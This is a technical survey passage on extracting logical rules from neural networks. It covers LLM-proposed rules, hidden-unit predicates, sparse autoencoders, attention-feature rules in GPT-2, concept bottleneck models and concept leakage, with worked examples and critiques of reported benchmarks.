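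RuleChef's rules have similar problems. The rule "specific_institutions" matches the bare word "Parliament", and only 47% of its matches on held-out text were correct. A rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. Kovács and colleagues fixed this by telling the language model in one sentence that such patterns are case numbers, and the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7% to 35.6%. Errors like these are easy to repair once someone reads the code or checks its matches.

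Singh and colleagues asked three doctoral students to rate how well Aug-Tree's added phrases matched the original phrase. Average ratings on the four datasets ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. This is good evidence that the phrases in a group share a meaning, but it doesn't show that each phrase has that meaning in every sentence. For example, one group for "good" includes "highly", which also occurs in "highly disappointing".

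### Data that the language model may have seen

Many of these tests use public tables that have been online for years, so a language model may have memorised the data as well as learned about the subject. Hiding the names makes a familiar table harder to recognise but also removes the clues the model needs to use general knowledge, so it doesn't separate the effects of memorisation and general knowledge.

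New data is a better test, and the results are mixed. Two of Han and colleagues' tables appeared after the language model's training data ended. With four labelled examples, FeatLLM's AUC was 55.6 on one and 92.2 on the other, hardly better than logistic regression's 53.5 and 92.0. On Adult, FeatLLM scored 86.7 and logistic regression 72.1. Memorization could explain why FeatLLM's lead was larger on Adult, but so could the subject matter, because one of the new tables is about soybean yields, which most text covers less than income, the subject of Adult. FeatLLM also did very well on the two invented tasks, which no language model could have memorized. CLIPPER's result on the economics abstracts also suggests that a language model can do well without memorization, though the abstracts are older than their labels.

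### Rules about the data or about a model

Nearly all these methods learn from the true labels, so their rules are not surrogates. Making CLIPPER produce surrogates would be simple, because the harness could use a black box's predictions as the labels. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, so CLIPPER has no fidelity figures.

RuleChef has a mode that learns from another model's answers. After 50 answers from a language model that sorted the bank's questions, RuleChef had 40 rules, which covered about half of the test questions with 96% precision. Kovács and colleagues measured precision against the correct labels, but the language model was itself 98% accurate, so the rules' fidelity to it on the covered questions was probably similar.

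A black box that behaves strangely would be a harder test. Background knowledge helps a language model find rules that are true of the world, but the purpose of an explanation is often to show where the black box departs from them. For example, a language model asked to explain the medical-school program that marked applicants down because of their surnames might propose rules about grades round after round and never test surnames. CLIPPER's harness would reject rules that didn't fit the decisions and give more weight to the unexplained cases, but it can't score a rule that the language model never writes. The method of Qiu and colleagues carries a greater risk. In its last step, the language model reviews each path through the tree and can replace the path's prediction if its confidence in another answer is high enough. If the tree were a surrogate, that step could overwrite the behaviour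 the tree was supposed to explain.

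## Can rules refer to what a network has learned inside?

Anyone with access to a network's internals can build rules from quantities the network computes instead of from a language model's proposals. DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN do this, but they translate the hidden units back into input columns in the final rules. Newer methods keep the units in the rules as hidden predicates, such as "unit 17 > 0.6", and explain each predicate separately. This makes the rules shorter, but most of the difficulty is then in explaining the predicates.

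### From units to rules

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, build rules of this kind with a program called NEUROLOGIC. It records the activation of every unit in a chosen layer on a set of labelled examples. For each unit and each class, it then tries every possible threshold and gives it a score called purity:

purity = (share of the class's examples at or above the threshold) + (share of all other examples below it).

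Suppose that a network sorts tweets by emotion, and that 20 of 100 tweets are sad. Here are three thresholds for one invented unit.

| Threshold | Sad tweets at or above it | Other tweets below it | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 18 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 |

The program would choose 0.6. A perfect unit scores 2. A useless one still scores 1, because a threshold below every activation gets the whole first group right and the whole second group wrong.

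Purity does not depend on how common the class is. If 20 tweets in 100 are sad, the predicate "unit > 0.6" is right for 18 of the 22 tweets it covers. If only one in 100 were sad, a predicate with the same purity would give about five false alarms for every sad tweet it found. One predicate is therefore rarely enough for an uncommon class.

NEUROLOGIC keeps the units with the highest purity for each class and turns each into a hidden predicate. Every example then has a pattern of predicates that are on or off, and each pattern that occurs in a class becomes a rule in a DNF. A decision tree then removes the literals that make no difference.

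Geng and colleagues give (P₁ AND P₂ AND P₃) OR P₄ as an example of a finished rule set for one class. Four predicates have 16 possible patterns, and this rule set is true for nine of them: the eight with P₄ on and the one with only P₄ off. If all nine occurred in the data, the first version of the DNF would have nine rules of four literals each, or 36 literals.

A tree can shorten this by testing P₄ first. It answers "yes" if P₄ is on. Otherwise it tests P₁, P₂ and P₃ in turn and answers "yes" only if all three are on. The second path is "NOT P₄ AND P₁ AND P₂ AND P₃", but "NOT P₄" is unnecessary because the first path already covers every case in which P₄ is on. Dropping it leaves four literals across the two paths. An input with only P₁ and P₂ on gets a "no", and an input with only P₄ on gets a "yes".

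The tree must also produce an output for patterns that never occurred in the data. With 15 predicates, there are 32,768 possible patterns, far more than most datasets contain, so the shortened rules extrapolate from a small share of them.

### Putting a predicate into terms of the input

For some units, grounding only requires reading the weights. In the tiny loan network, the predicate "h > 0" was the halfspace literal "loan > 0.3 × income", and any unit in the first hidden layer of an ordinary network can be read the same way. A unit in a deeper layer combines many such conditions, so the inputs that switch it on can form a complicated region.

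Geng and colleagues discuss describing the region by keeping the weighted sums, restating them using knowledge of the subject, or approximating the region with thresholds on single columns. More generally, they treat grounding as program synthesis, in which the analyst supplies simple statements about the input and an automatic search tries to combine them into a short formula that is true when the predicate is on.

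In tests on small tables, C5.0, a decision tree program descended from C4.5, grounded the predicates from the last hidden layer. The final rules in those tests therefore compare single columns with thresholds, as the rules from ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN do.

### A column of totals among the averages

The tests compare NEUROLOGIC with C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN on four datasets for which the older methods already had published results. C5.0 learned from the network's outputs and did not use its hidden layers. XOR is an artificial dataset with ten random inputs between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Magic contains telescope signals, and the two METABRIC datasets contain measurements from breast cancer patients. The C5.0 and ECLAIRE figures below come from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, and the CGXPLAIN figures come from Hemker and colleagues. Each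 cell gives fidelity, then the average number of rules.

| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 | 91.4%, 87 | 92.4%, 3.6 |
| Magic | 85.4%, 58 | 87.4%, 396 | 91.5%, 7.4 |
| METABRIC, receptor status | 93.0%, 22 | 94.7%, 48 | 94.7%, 5.9 |
| METABRIC, tumour type | 89.3%, 13 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.6%, 6.8 |

XOR is the parity of two statements, so testing either one first doesn't help, and C5.0 finds nothing. Two rules with two literals each would be exact, but ECLAIRE uses 87 rules. DeepRED does far worse, with about 9,150 rules and a fidelity of 88.1%.

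Little of CGXPLAIN's advantage comes from the hidden layers. On XOR, an artificial task, it kept no corrections from them, and on the other three datasets Hemker and colleagues found that fidelity fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points without them. ECLAIRE gained nothing from the hidden layers on a task of recognising 26 letters, where its fidelity was 55.7%, compared with 60.3% for C5.0. Treating the original inputs as one more layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7%.

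Hemker and colleagues also tested ECLAIRE on the HELOC credit data and reported 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy. They probably swapped the two numbers, because the methods compared with R2N on the same data were only 69% to 72% accurate.

NEUROLOGIC's comparison lists ECLAIRE's average clause length on XOR as 263, where a clause is one rule. This cannot be an average, because XOR has ten inputs and a rule needs at most a lower and an upper limit for each, or 20 literals in total. Geng and colleagues noticed that the two earlier papers disagreed, concluded that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had underestimated the length, and adopted the figures of Hemker and colleagues. But Hemker and colleagues define their measure as the number of literals summed over all rules, and multiplying the average rule length by the number of rules reconciles the two papers.

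| Dataset | ECLAIRE's rules | Average literals per rule | Product | Total in Hemker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 87 | 3.03 | 263.6 | 263 |
| Magic | 396.2 | 3.82 | 1,513.5 | 1,513.4 |
| METABRIC, receptor status | 48.4 | 2.84 | 137.5 | 137.6 |
| METABRIC, tumour type | 30 | 2.49 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

NEUROLOGIC's entries are averages, because one lists a length of 6.8 for a rule set with 10.8 clauses, and a total of 6.8 would mean less than one literal per clause. The column thus compares averages for NEUROLOGIC with totals for its rivals. In that row, NEUROLOGIC's clauses are longer than ECLAIRE's average on any of the four datasets. Its total is about 73 literals, while CGXPLAIN's highest reported total is 32.2. Geng and colleagues also don't state whether they counted literals before or after grounding. If they counted hidden predicates, the rules that a person reads would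 probably be even longer. The benchmark therefore doesn't support the claim that NEUROLOGIC's clauses are shorter.

### An emotion classifier

NEUROLOGIC's more interesting test used DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters that is still far beyond what DeepRED can handle. Geng and colleagues studied a version that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness with 80.59% accuracy. They built a separate rule set from each layer, starting with 15 predicates per emotion.

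| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Rules for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The rules from layer 6 contain about four to six literals each, and nearly all of these require a unit to be on. The top five predicates for an emotion are often enough.

Rules that are as accurate as the network do not necessarily agree with it. If the two made their mistakes on different tweets, they would agree on only about 61% of all tweets. The match in accuracy is also less surprising in the last layer than it would be earlier, because by then the network has almost computed its output, and a single unit identifies joy with a purity of 1.85. A rule about that unit comes close to "if z is yes, then yes", where z is the black box's output. The early layers look worse than they are because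 NEUROLOGIC reads only the units at the position that the final classifier uses, and in the first layers much of the information is probably still at the positions of the individual words.

So the value of the explanation depends on the grounding. To ground the predicates, Geng and colleagues mask one word of a tweet at a time. If this switches a predicate off and makes a rule fail, they count the word as a cause and record whether it was in the first or last fifth of the sentence, or near the subject or the main verb. They then rank word-position pairs by how often masking the word had this effect, with extra weight for rare words.

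For the main sadness rule in layer 1, the top pairs include "the" and "i" near the end of a sentence. In layer 6, almost all of them contain words such as "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". The same words recur in several positions, so position seems to matter little in that layer.

The evidence for individual predicates varies widely. Masking "sad" near the end of a sentence switched off one layer-6 unit in 21 of 27 cases. But for the five purest joy units in that layer, no listed word has more than three such cases, and some, such as "playful", have only one.

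Geng and colleagues compared the grounded rules with EmoLex, a dictionary of words that people associate with emotions. The grounded rules identified sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.50, and the dictionary with 0.30. The rules did better partly because they leave out words such as "terrorism" that also occur in angry tweets. Still, 0.50 is low next to the 80.6% accuracy of the ungrounded rules. Although F1 and accuracy are different measures, translating the hidden predicates into words probably lost much of what they detect.

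### Rules that a solver can check

A program can sometimes prove that a rule about hidden predicates always holds, even if the predicates have not been grounded. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to the activations in one layer and keeps as rules the paths that made no errors on the training data. The tool then passes a rule to a solver called Marabou, which searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different output from the one the rule predicts. If Marabou shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved.

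One rule for a network that reads handwritten digits uses a layer of 32 units to predict a 2. When it applied to a test image, it was right 94.7% of the time, but it applied to only 18% of the 2s. In 20 minutes, the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

A rule for the digit 5 did much better. It found 78% of the 5s without an error, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. However, the rule uses a layer of ten units, evidently the network's scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the other nine, so it amounts to little more than choosing the digit with the highest score. The proof is also narrower than the rule, covering only images whose pixels and unit values stay within the ranges seen in the training images that satisfied the rule.

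Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, looking for rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. The tree could use any of 263,168 activations but was trained on only about 350 images. Its main rule for correct answers made no errors in training. On test images, CLIP was right in 67.0% of the cases the rule covered, but the reported percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of all 149 test images, or 67.1%. CLIP was therefore no more likely to be right when the rule applied than on the test set as a whole. Gopinath and colleagues say that these rules "show potential", but with so many activations to search, the rule's conditions seem to have fit the training images by chance.

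### Filters as predicates

Hidden predicates suit image networks better than most other networks, because the units in image networks often respond to something visible. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image, and each filter produces a map of where it found its pattern. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) showed that a logic program can approximate how filters in several layers depend on one another. The program lost information as more layers were chained together, much as happens with layer-by-layer substitution in DeepRED. Filters in the last layer often picked out a recognisable subgroup of a class.

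*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes NeSyFOLD, which turns filters into named literals. NeSyFOLD converts each filter's output for an image to on or off, producing a table with one row per image and one column per filter. An ordinary rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, then finds rules that predict the class. At this stage a rule might be "if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off, the room is a bedroom".

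The names come from images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. NeSyFOLD compares the regions where a filter is active with these outlines and names the filter after the objects those regions overlap. If filter 12 is mostly active on beds and filter 40 on toilets, the rule becomes "if there is a bed and no toilet, the room is a bedroom".

This is as readable as a rule about columns, but a name can overstate what a filter detects. If most of the striped cloth in the images were bedding, a filter that responds to striped cloth would overlap with beds and be named "bed", but it would fail on a bed with plain sheets. The names also come only from the annotators' list, so anything the network has learned that nobody outlined will get the wrong name or none.

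### Blurring the image to find what a predicate needs

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed list by changing the image and observing the effect on the predicate. It starts in the network's last layer, where each class's score is a weighted sum of unit activations. For a given image, it ranks the units by how much they add to the predicted class's score. It then adds the units' contributions to all class scores, one unit at a time in that order, and stops once the predicted class has the highest score.

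Here is an invented case with two classes, in which the network predicts "fox".

| Unit, in order | Adds to "fox" | Adds to "wolf" | Running scores, fox and wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 and 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 and 3.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 3.6 and 3.0 |

The method stops after unit 3 and selects units 7 and 3. Unit 3 would have been enough without unit 7, which favours "wolf". So the selected set is short but not always the shortest, and it can include a unit that favours a rival class.

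The method turns a selected unit into a predicate by setting a threshold for each class. For a positive activation, the threshold is the unit's lowest value among the training images of that class for which the method selected the unit. In tests on four networks, the typical image needed few units. The median was one for the convolutional network ResNet-50, three for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and four and seven for the other two. On new images, more than 97% of the selected units that had a threshold for the predicted class met it.

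These predicates do not form a rule set. Knowing which ones are on does not by itself determine the class, because the method's selection of units depends on exact activations, which the predicates discard. A unit can be on in most images of a class and rarely matter. One ViT predicate was on in 78% of the images of its class, but the method selected its unit in only 10%.

The grounding step blurs part of the image and checks whether the predicate switches off. It starts with the areas that affect the unit most, as shown by a heatmap. If the predicate stays on, the program also blurs areas with weaker effects until the predicate switches off or the search fails. People then compare the successful regions across many images and look for a common theme, such as a bird's beak or a squirrel's tail.

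This search succeeded for 274 of 276 predicates in ViT and 116 of 129 in ResNet. But the regions were large, with a median of 24% of the image for ViT and 46% for ResNet. When Geng, Jiang and colleagues placed rectangles of similar size at random in the ResNet images, 105 of the 129 predicates switched off. Blurring nearly half a photograph removes a lot of detail wherever the blur falls, so a successful test is only modest evidence that the unit depends on that region.

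The regions did help people predict a model's answers in some tasks. In an experiment with 465 participants, those who had seen the regions predicted whether a model would answer "husky" or "wolf" with 91% accuracy in the last session, compared with 70% for those who saw no explanation. For two kinds of fox, they did no better than the others. The explanations were boxes drawn on images, without rules, so the experiment tested only the grounding.

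### Sparse autoencoders

One ResNet unit responded to both foxes' ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. Geng, Jiang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class partly because units are often shared in this way. This sharing is a serious problem for rules because "unit 1878 is on" then has no single meaning. Sawant and Krejčí give the usual explanation, which is that a network has to represent more properties than it has units, so it spreads each property over many units and uses each unit for many properties.

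A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this mixing. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. Let x be the list of activations at one word. The SAE computes a strength f for each of its features and sets negative strengths to zero. It then tries to rebuild x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed list of numbers, as long as x, that stands for one feature. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes active features, so most strengths end up at zero. At the word "Montreal", for example, the sum might reduce to 1.2 × [Canadian city] + 0.7 × [French-speaking place]. "The strength of [Canadian city] is above zero" can then serve as a literal in the same way as a condition on a unit.

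An SAE learns its features without labels, so they need grounding too. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The guess is subjective, and it can miss anything that prevents the feature from activating, because the collection leaves out texts where that happens.

### Rules about attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replace this guesswork with rules read from the model's weights. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, a component called an attention head combines information from the tokens so far, drawing more on some than on others. Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and used existing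 SAEs to describe the heads' inputs.

The activation of an output feature is then

max(0, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ),

where a is the share of attention that a token receives and v is how strongly the features at that token promote the output feature. The shares a add up to 1, while v can be negative. Two scores computed from the weights determine most of this. The attention score shows how strongly a feature at the current token directs attention to another feature earlier in the text. The value score shows how much that earlier feature promotes the output feature.

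When the value score and the attention score are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token to occur somewhere before another. One output feature in the first layer has the rule "'If' occurred earlier AND the current token is 'then'". The value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score from "then" to "If" is 0.132.

A feature that attracts attention but has a negative value score produces an absence rule. One output feature becomes active at "com" in a web address because "com" attends to the earlier "://". "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 versus 0.079), but its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Suppose that every feature has a strength of 1, and that "://" normally receives 80% of the attention while the rest goes to tokens that have no effect. The activation is then 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter" takes 60% of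 the attention and leaves "://" with 30%, the activation falls to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 = 0.032. Nearly all of this drop comes from the attention that "://" lost, rather than from the negative value of "twitter".

Counting rules arise when attention spreads over many tokens. If every opening bracket has a value of +1 and every closing bracket −1, and all of them receive equal attention, the sum is positive exactly when there are more opening brackets. An attention head can make this comparison in one step, while a rule set in DNF would need a great many rules, as it did for "at least 8 of 15". In GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tended to be more active when the word "games" had occurred several times. They isolated only a few examples and did not estimate how common such rules are.

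Finding skip-gram rules is again a search problem, since the input SAE's 24,576 features make about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's influence on a small set of texts. The top pairs form a DNF in which every rule has two literals.

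Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 such rules described most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules than those in early layers and still matched less closely. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules had to separate the texts that activated a feature most from random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts seldom contain near misses, such as an "If" and a "then" that belong to different sentences, so the test would rarely expose a rule that is too broad.

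Absence rules are common, though the exact share is uncertain. Friedman and colleagues report them for over a fourth of first-layer features in one place, over a third in another, and a majority of features across all layers. Their chart by layer shows the share rising in higher layers, which would explain the larger figure. These figures count every feature for which the weights contain a suppressing feature, even if the suppressing feature rarely occurs. In real text, only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature. When the researchers added a suppressing word to the start of first-layer examples, activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. Someone who looked only at the most active examples would therefore be unlikely to discover this effect.

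The rules cover only part of the model. They specify when an output feature becomes active, but not what it means or how it affects the next word. The conditions refer to actual tokens in the first layer, but in later layers they refer to features that need their own rules, so a complete description grows longer with every layer. That description must also cover the layers between the attention heads, which Friedman and colleagues leave out. Sawant and Krejčí describe transcoders, which replace such a layer with a more readable substitute. In their example, a feature for "Michael Jordan" and a feature for "sport" combine to activate one for "discussion about basketball", which is effectively an AND rule. Researchers have mostly used transcoders to trace how a model handles one particular text, taking the attention on that text as given. Friedman and colleagues intend their rules to hold for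 every text, and they suggest combining the two kinds of description as a next step.

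## What if people name the concepts first?

Naming a hidden unit is difficult because the network learns the unit first and people look for a word afterwards. With a concept bottleneck model, people instead list the concepts first, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and training then makes one unit match each concept. The model computes its final prediction from those units alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays through ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species in the CUB collection of 11,788 bird photographs through 112 yes-or-no concepts. A user can change the model's value for a single concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value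 and get a new grade.

### From pixels back to a table

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers. The concept units turn it into one row of a table, as in this invented example.

| Photograph | Black wings | Hooked beak | Webbed feet | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | crow |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | cormorant |
| 3 | no | no | yes | mallard |

When people name the concepts first, a neural network fills in a small table whose columns are those concepts. Rule learners such as RIPPER and BRCG were designed for small tables with meaningful columns, and can find rules like "if black wings AND NOT webbed feet, then crow". A reader knows what "black wings" means, but not how the network detects them.

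For the last step, Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum for birds, with 112 weights per species, and a small neural network for X-rays, rather than rules learned from their tables. The step from concepts to X-ray grade was therefore still a black box, though one with only ten readable inputs. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On birds, the error rate was 17.5% for an ordinary network, 19.9% when the two halves of the bottleneck model were trained together, and 24.0% when the last step was trained only on the true concept labels.

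### Two ways to get rules from concepts

"Logic Explained Networks" (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network trained to use few concepts. A program then rounds every concept to true or false, lists the combinations for which the network predicts the class, and simplifies the list. For example, "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" becomes "nose". A formula such as "snow AND tree" for wolves would reveal that the training photographs of wolves shared a background. The network still makes the predictions, so the formula is a surrogate for it.

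In deep concept reasoning, the rule itself produces the answer. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, represent each concept both as a truth value between 0 and 1 and as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For each class, one small network uses the embeddings to select the relevant concepts, and another determines whether each should appear with a NOT. The program then evaluates the resulting rule on the truth values. Here is their banana example, with the truth values changed to show partial truth.

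| Concept | Truth value | Relevant? | Literal | Value of literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1.0 | no | none | ignored |
| round | 0.1 | yes | NOT round | 0.9 |
| yellow | 0.8 | yes | yellow | 0.8 |

AND takes the smallest value, so "banana" gets 0.8. In a test on adding two handwritten digits, the method learned that the sum is 17 if one digit is an 8 and the other a 9. Its accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 98.0% for the best system given the rules in advance.

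However, the networks write a new rule for every input. On the hardest tasks, where the truth values lacked some of the necessary information, the method's AUC was up to about 25 points higher than that of readable models. The rule uses only truth values, so the missing information must have come in through the choice of rule. A network that had already identified a banana from the embeddings could write a rule that is true of it. The rule shows how the program computed the answer, but not why the networks chose that rule.

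### Logic gates between concepts and classes

A plain bottleneck model with a weighted sum has the opposite problem, because its last step is fixed but cannot express some simple relations. Suppose the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true, which is the parity problem with two statements. The weights a and b must each exceed the threshold t. When neither concept is true, the sum is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is also above t, and the model wrongly outputs "yes" when both are true.

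*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic units between the concepts and the weighted sum. Each unit takes one pair of concepts. A gate outputs yes or no for each of the four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, and all 16 are available to every unit. Each gate is a formula for values between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can work. AND is A × B, OR is A + B − AB, and XOR ("exactly one") is A + B − 2AB.

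A unit learns 16 weights that add up to 1, and outputs the largest weighted gate value. Vemuri and colleagues give the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on conditions. Suppose the score is 0.9 for "white fur" and 0.2 for "brown fur", and three gates share all the weight.

| Gate | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.9 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.518 |
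| OR | 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.184 |
| AND | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The unit outputs 0.518. Each class score is a weighted sum of such outputs. If the "arctic fox" score uses a weight of 3 for this unit and a weight of 2 for another unit whose output is 0.8, the score is 3 × 0.518 + 2 × 0.8 ≈ 3.15. As in FLARE, the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Because the unit outputs the largest product, it can stand for different logical conditions in different pictures, unless one gate has nearly all the weight. For example, if both scores were 0.95, XOR would contribute 0.07 and OR 0.20, so the output would come from OR. If one gate does have nearly all the weight, the class score simplifies to a weighted sum of concepts and products of two concepts, which statisticians call interaction terms, because all 16 formulas are combinations of A, B, their product AB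 and a constant.

Vemuri and colleagues compared their model with a plain weighted sum and with a version that uses a small neural network in place of the sum. The figures are validation accuracies.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Weighted sum | Small network | LogicCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 312 | 75.2% | 72.6% | 81.1% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 85 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
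| CIFAR100 (objects) | 100 | 925 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| SUN (scenes) | 539 | 102 | about 85% | not reported | about 85% |

The gain on birds is large, and the small network does not match it. On CIFAR100, the small network achieves nearly three-quarters of the gain, so most of that gain probably comes from going beyond a weighted sum rather than from logic in particular.

When Vemuri and colleagues generated data from known formulas, the model recovered them exactly. For "an odd number of these three statements are true", it learned a chain of two XOR gates, whereas deep concept reasoning needed a list of three-literal rules. On real photographs of birds, however, adding a second layer of gates to allow longer formulas lowered accuracy to 77.6%, and a third layer lowered it to 58.8%.

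Randomly chosen pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs. The bird model has 250 units, and 312 concepts form 48,516 pairs, so a random choice covers about 0.5% of them. In one learned condition, a grasshopper sparrow has either grey as its primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. This condition may help tell sparrows apart, but its presence in the model is not evidence that the two properties belong together.

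### Who supplies the labels?

Labelling 11,788 bird photographs for 112 concepts takes 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. The original answers contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label. The labels then describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a network can predict them all by identifying the species.

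Some evidence suggests that networks do this. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of concept model on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although five of the six had a concept accuracy of at least 95% on ordinary photographs.

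Language and vision-language models can supply labels much more cheaply. A language model lists useful concepts for each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each concept matches each image. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with experts' labels. They found the two could differ considerably even when experts had written the list of concepts, and that models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

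In the LogicCBM experiments, a language model produced the CIFAR100 concepts and assigned them to whole classes. Its list for "chair" includes "a person", "an office" and "a computer", so every photograph of a chair is labelled as showing all three. A logical condition about "a computer" in the LogicCBM model may therefore have little to do with whether the photograph shows a computer.

### Leakage

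A list of concepts may also leave out something the task needs. PartImageNet labels 40 parts of animals and objects, many of them shared by several of its 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues found that a classifier given the true labels for all 40 parts got only about 12% of images right, but bottleneck models that passed on numerical scores for the same parts got 71% to 75% right.

The extra information must have been in the scores. This is leakage, in which a concept's numerical score contains information beyond the meaning of its name. Suppose the right answer is "yes" if concept 1 OR concept 2 is true, and a model gives these scores for concept 1.

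| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Right answer | Leaky score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no | 0.1 |
| false | true | yes | 0.4 |
| true | false | yes | 0.9 |
| true | true | yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score detects concept 1 perfectly. But the rule "score > 0.25" also gives the right answer in every row without using concept 2. If a person corrects the score in the second row to its true value, 0, the answer becomes wrong.

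*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as the information a score gives about the answer beyond what the true concept gives. If the four rows are equally common, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether concept 1 is true reduces it by 38%, to 0.5 bits on average. The leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage for this concept is the remaining 62%.

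In one experiment, two models classified pictures of coloured shapes. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task, so those scores could not distinguish them. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model still got everything right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model's training had given one-tenth as much weight to getting the concepts right.

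Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when they removed concepts from the list, in 14 of 15 comparisons, and when the last step was too simple for the task, in 7 of 9. The second finding supports using logic gates, because a model that can express "exactly one of A and B" is less likely to encode that relation in a concept score. Vemuri and colleagues did not measure leakage, but their bird model may have it. The concept labels had a weight of only 0.01 in training, and raising it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2%. This drop is what one would expect if much of the accuracy depended on leaked information, though too much weight on the concepts can also make training fail for other reasons.

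### Closing the leak, or accepting it

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to round each concept to true or false before the last step. These "hard" concepts also suit rules best, because each is already a literal. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage with them, but the loss of accuracy varied greatly.

| Dataset | Hard concepts | Numerical concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
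| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Rounding the concepts to hard values doesn't reduce accuracy on birds, where the concept list is detailed. On PartImageNet it makes the model nearly useless, which at least shows how little the 40 parts explain. Models with hard concepts also failed the swapped-attribute test, so rounding doesn't make the concept detectors reliable.

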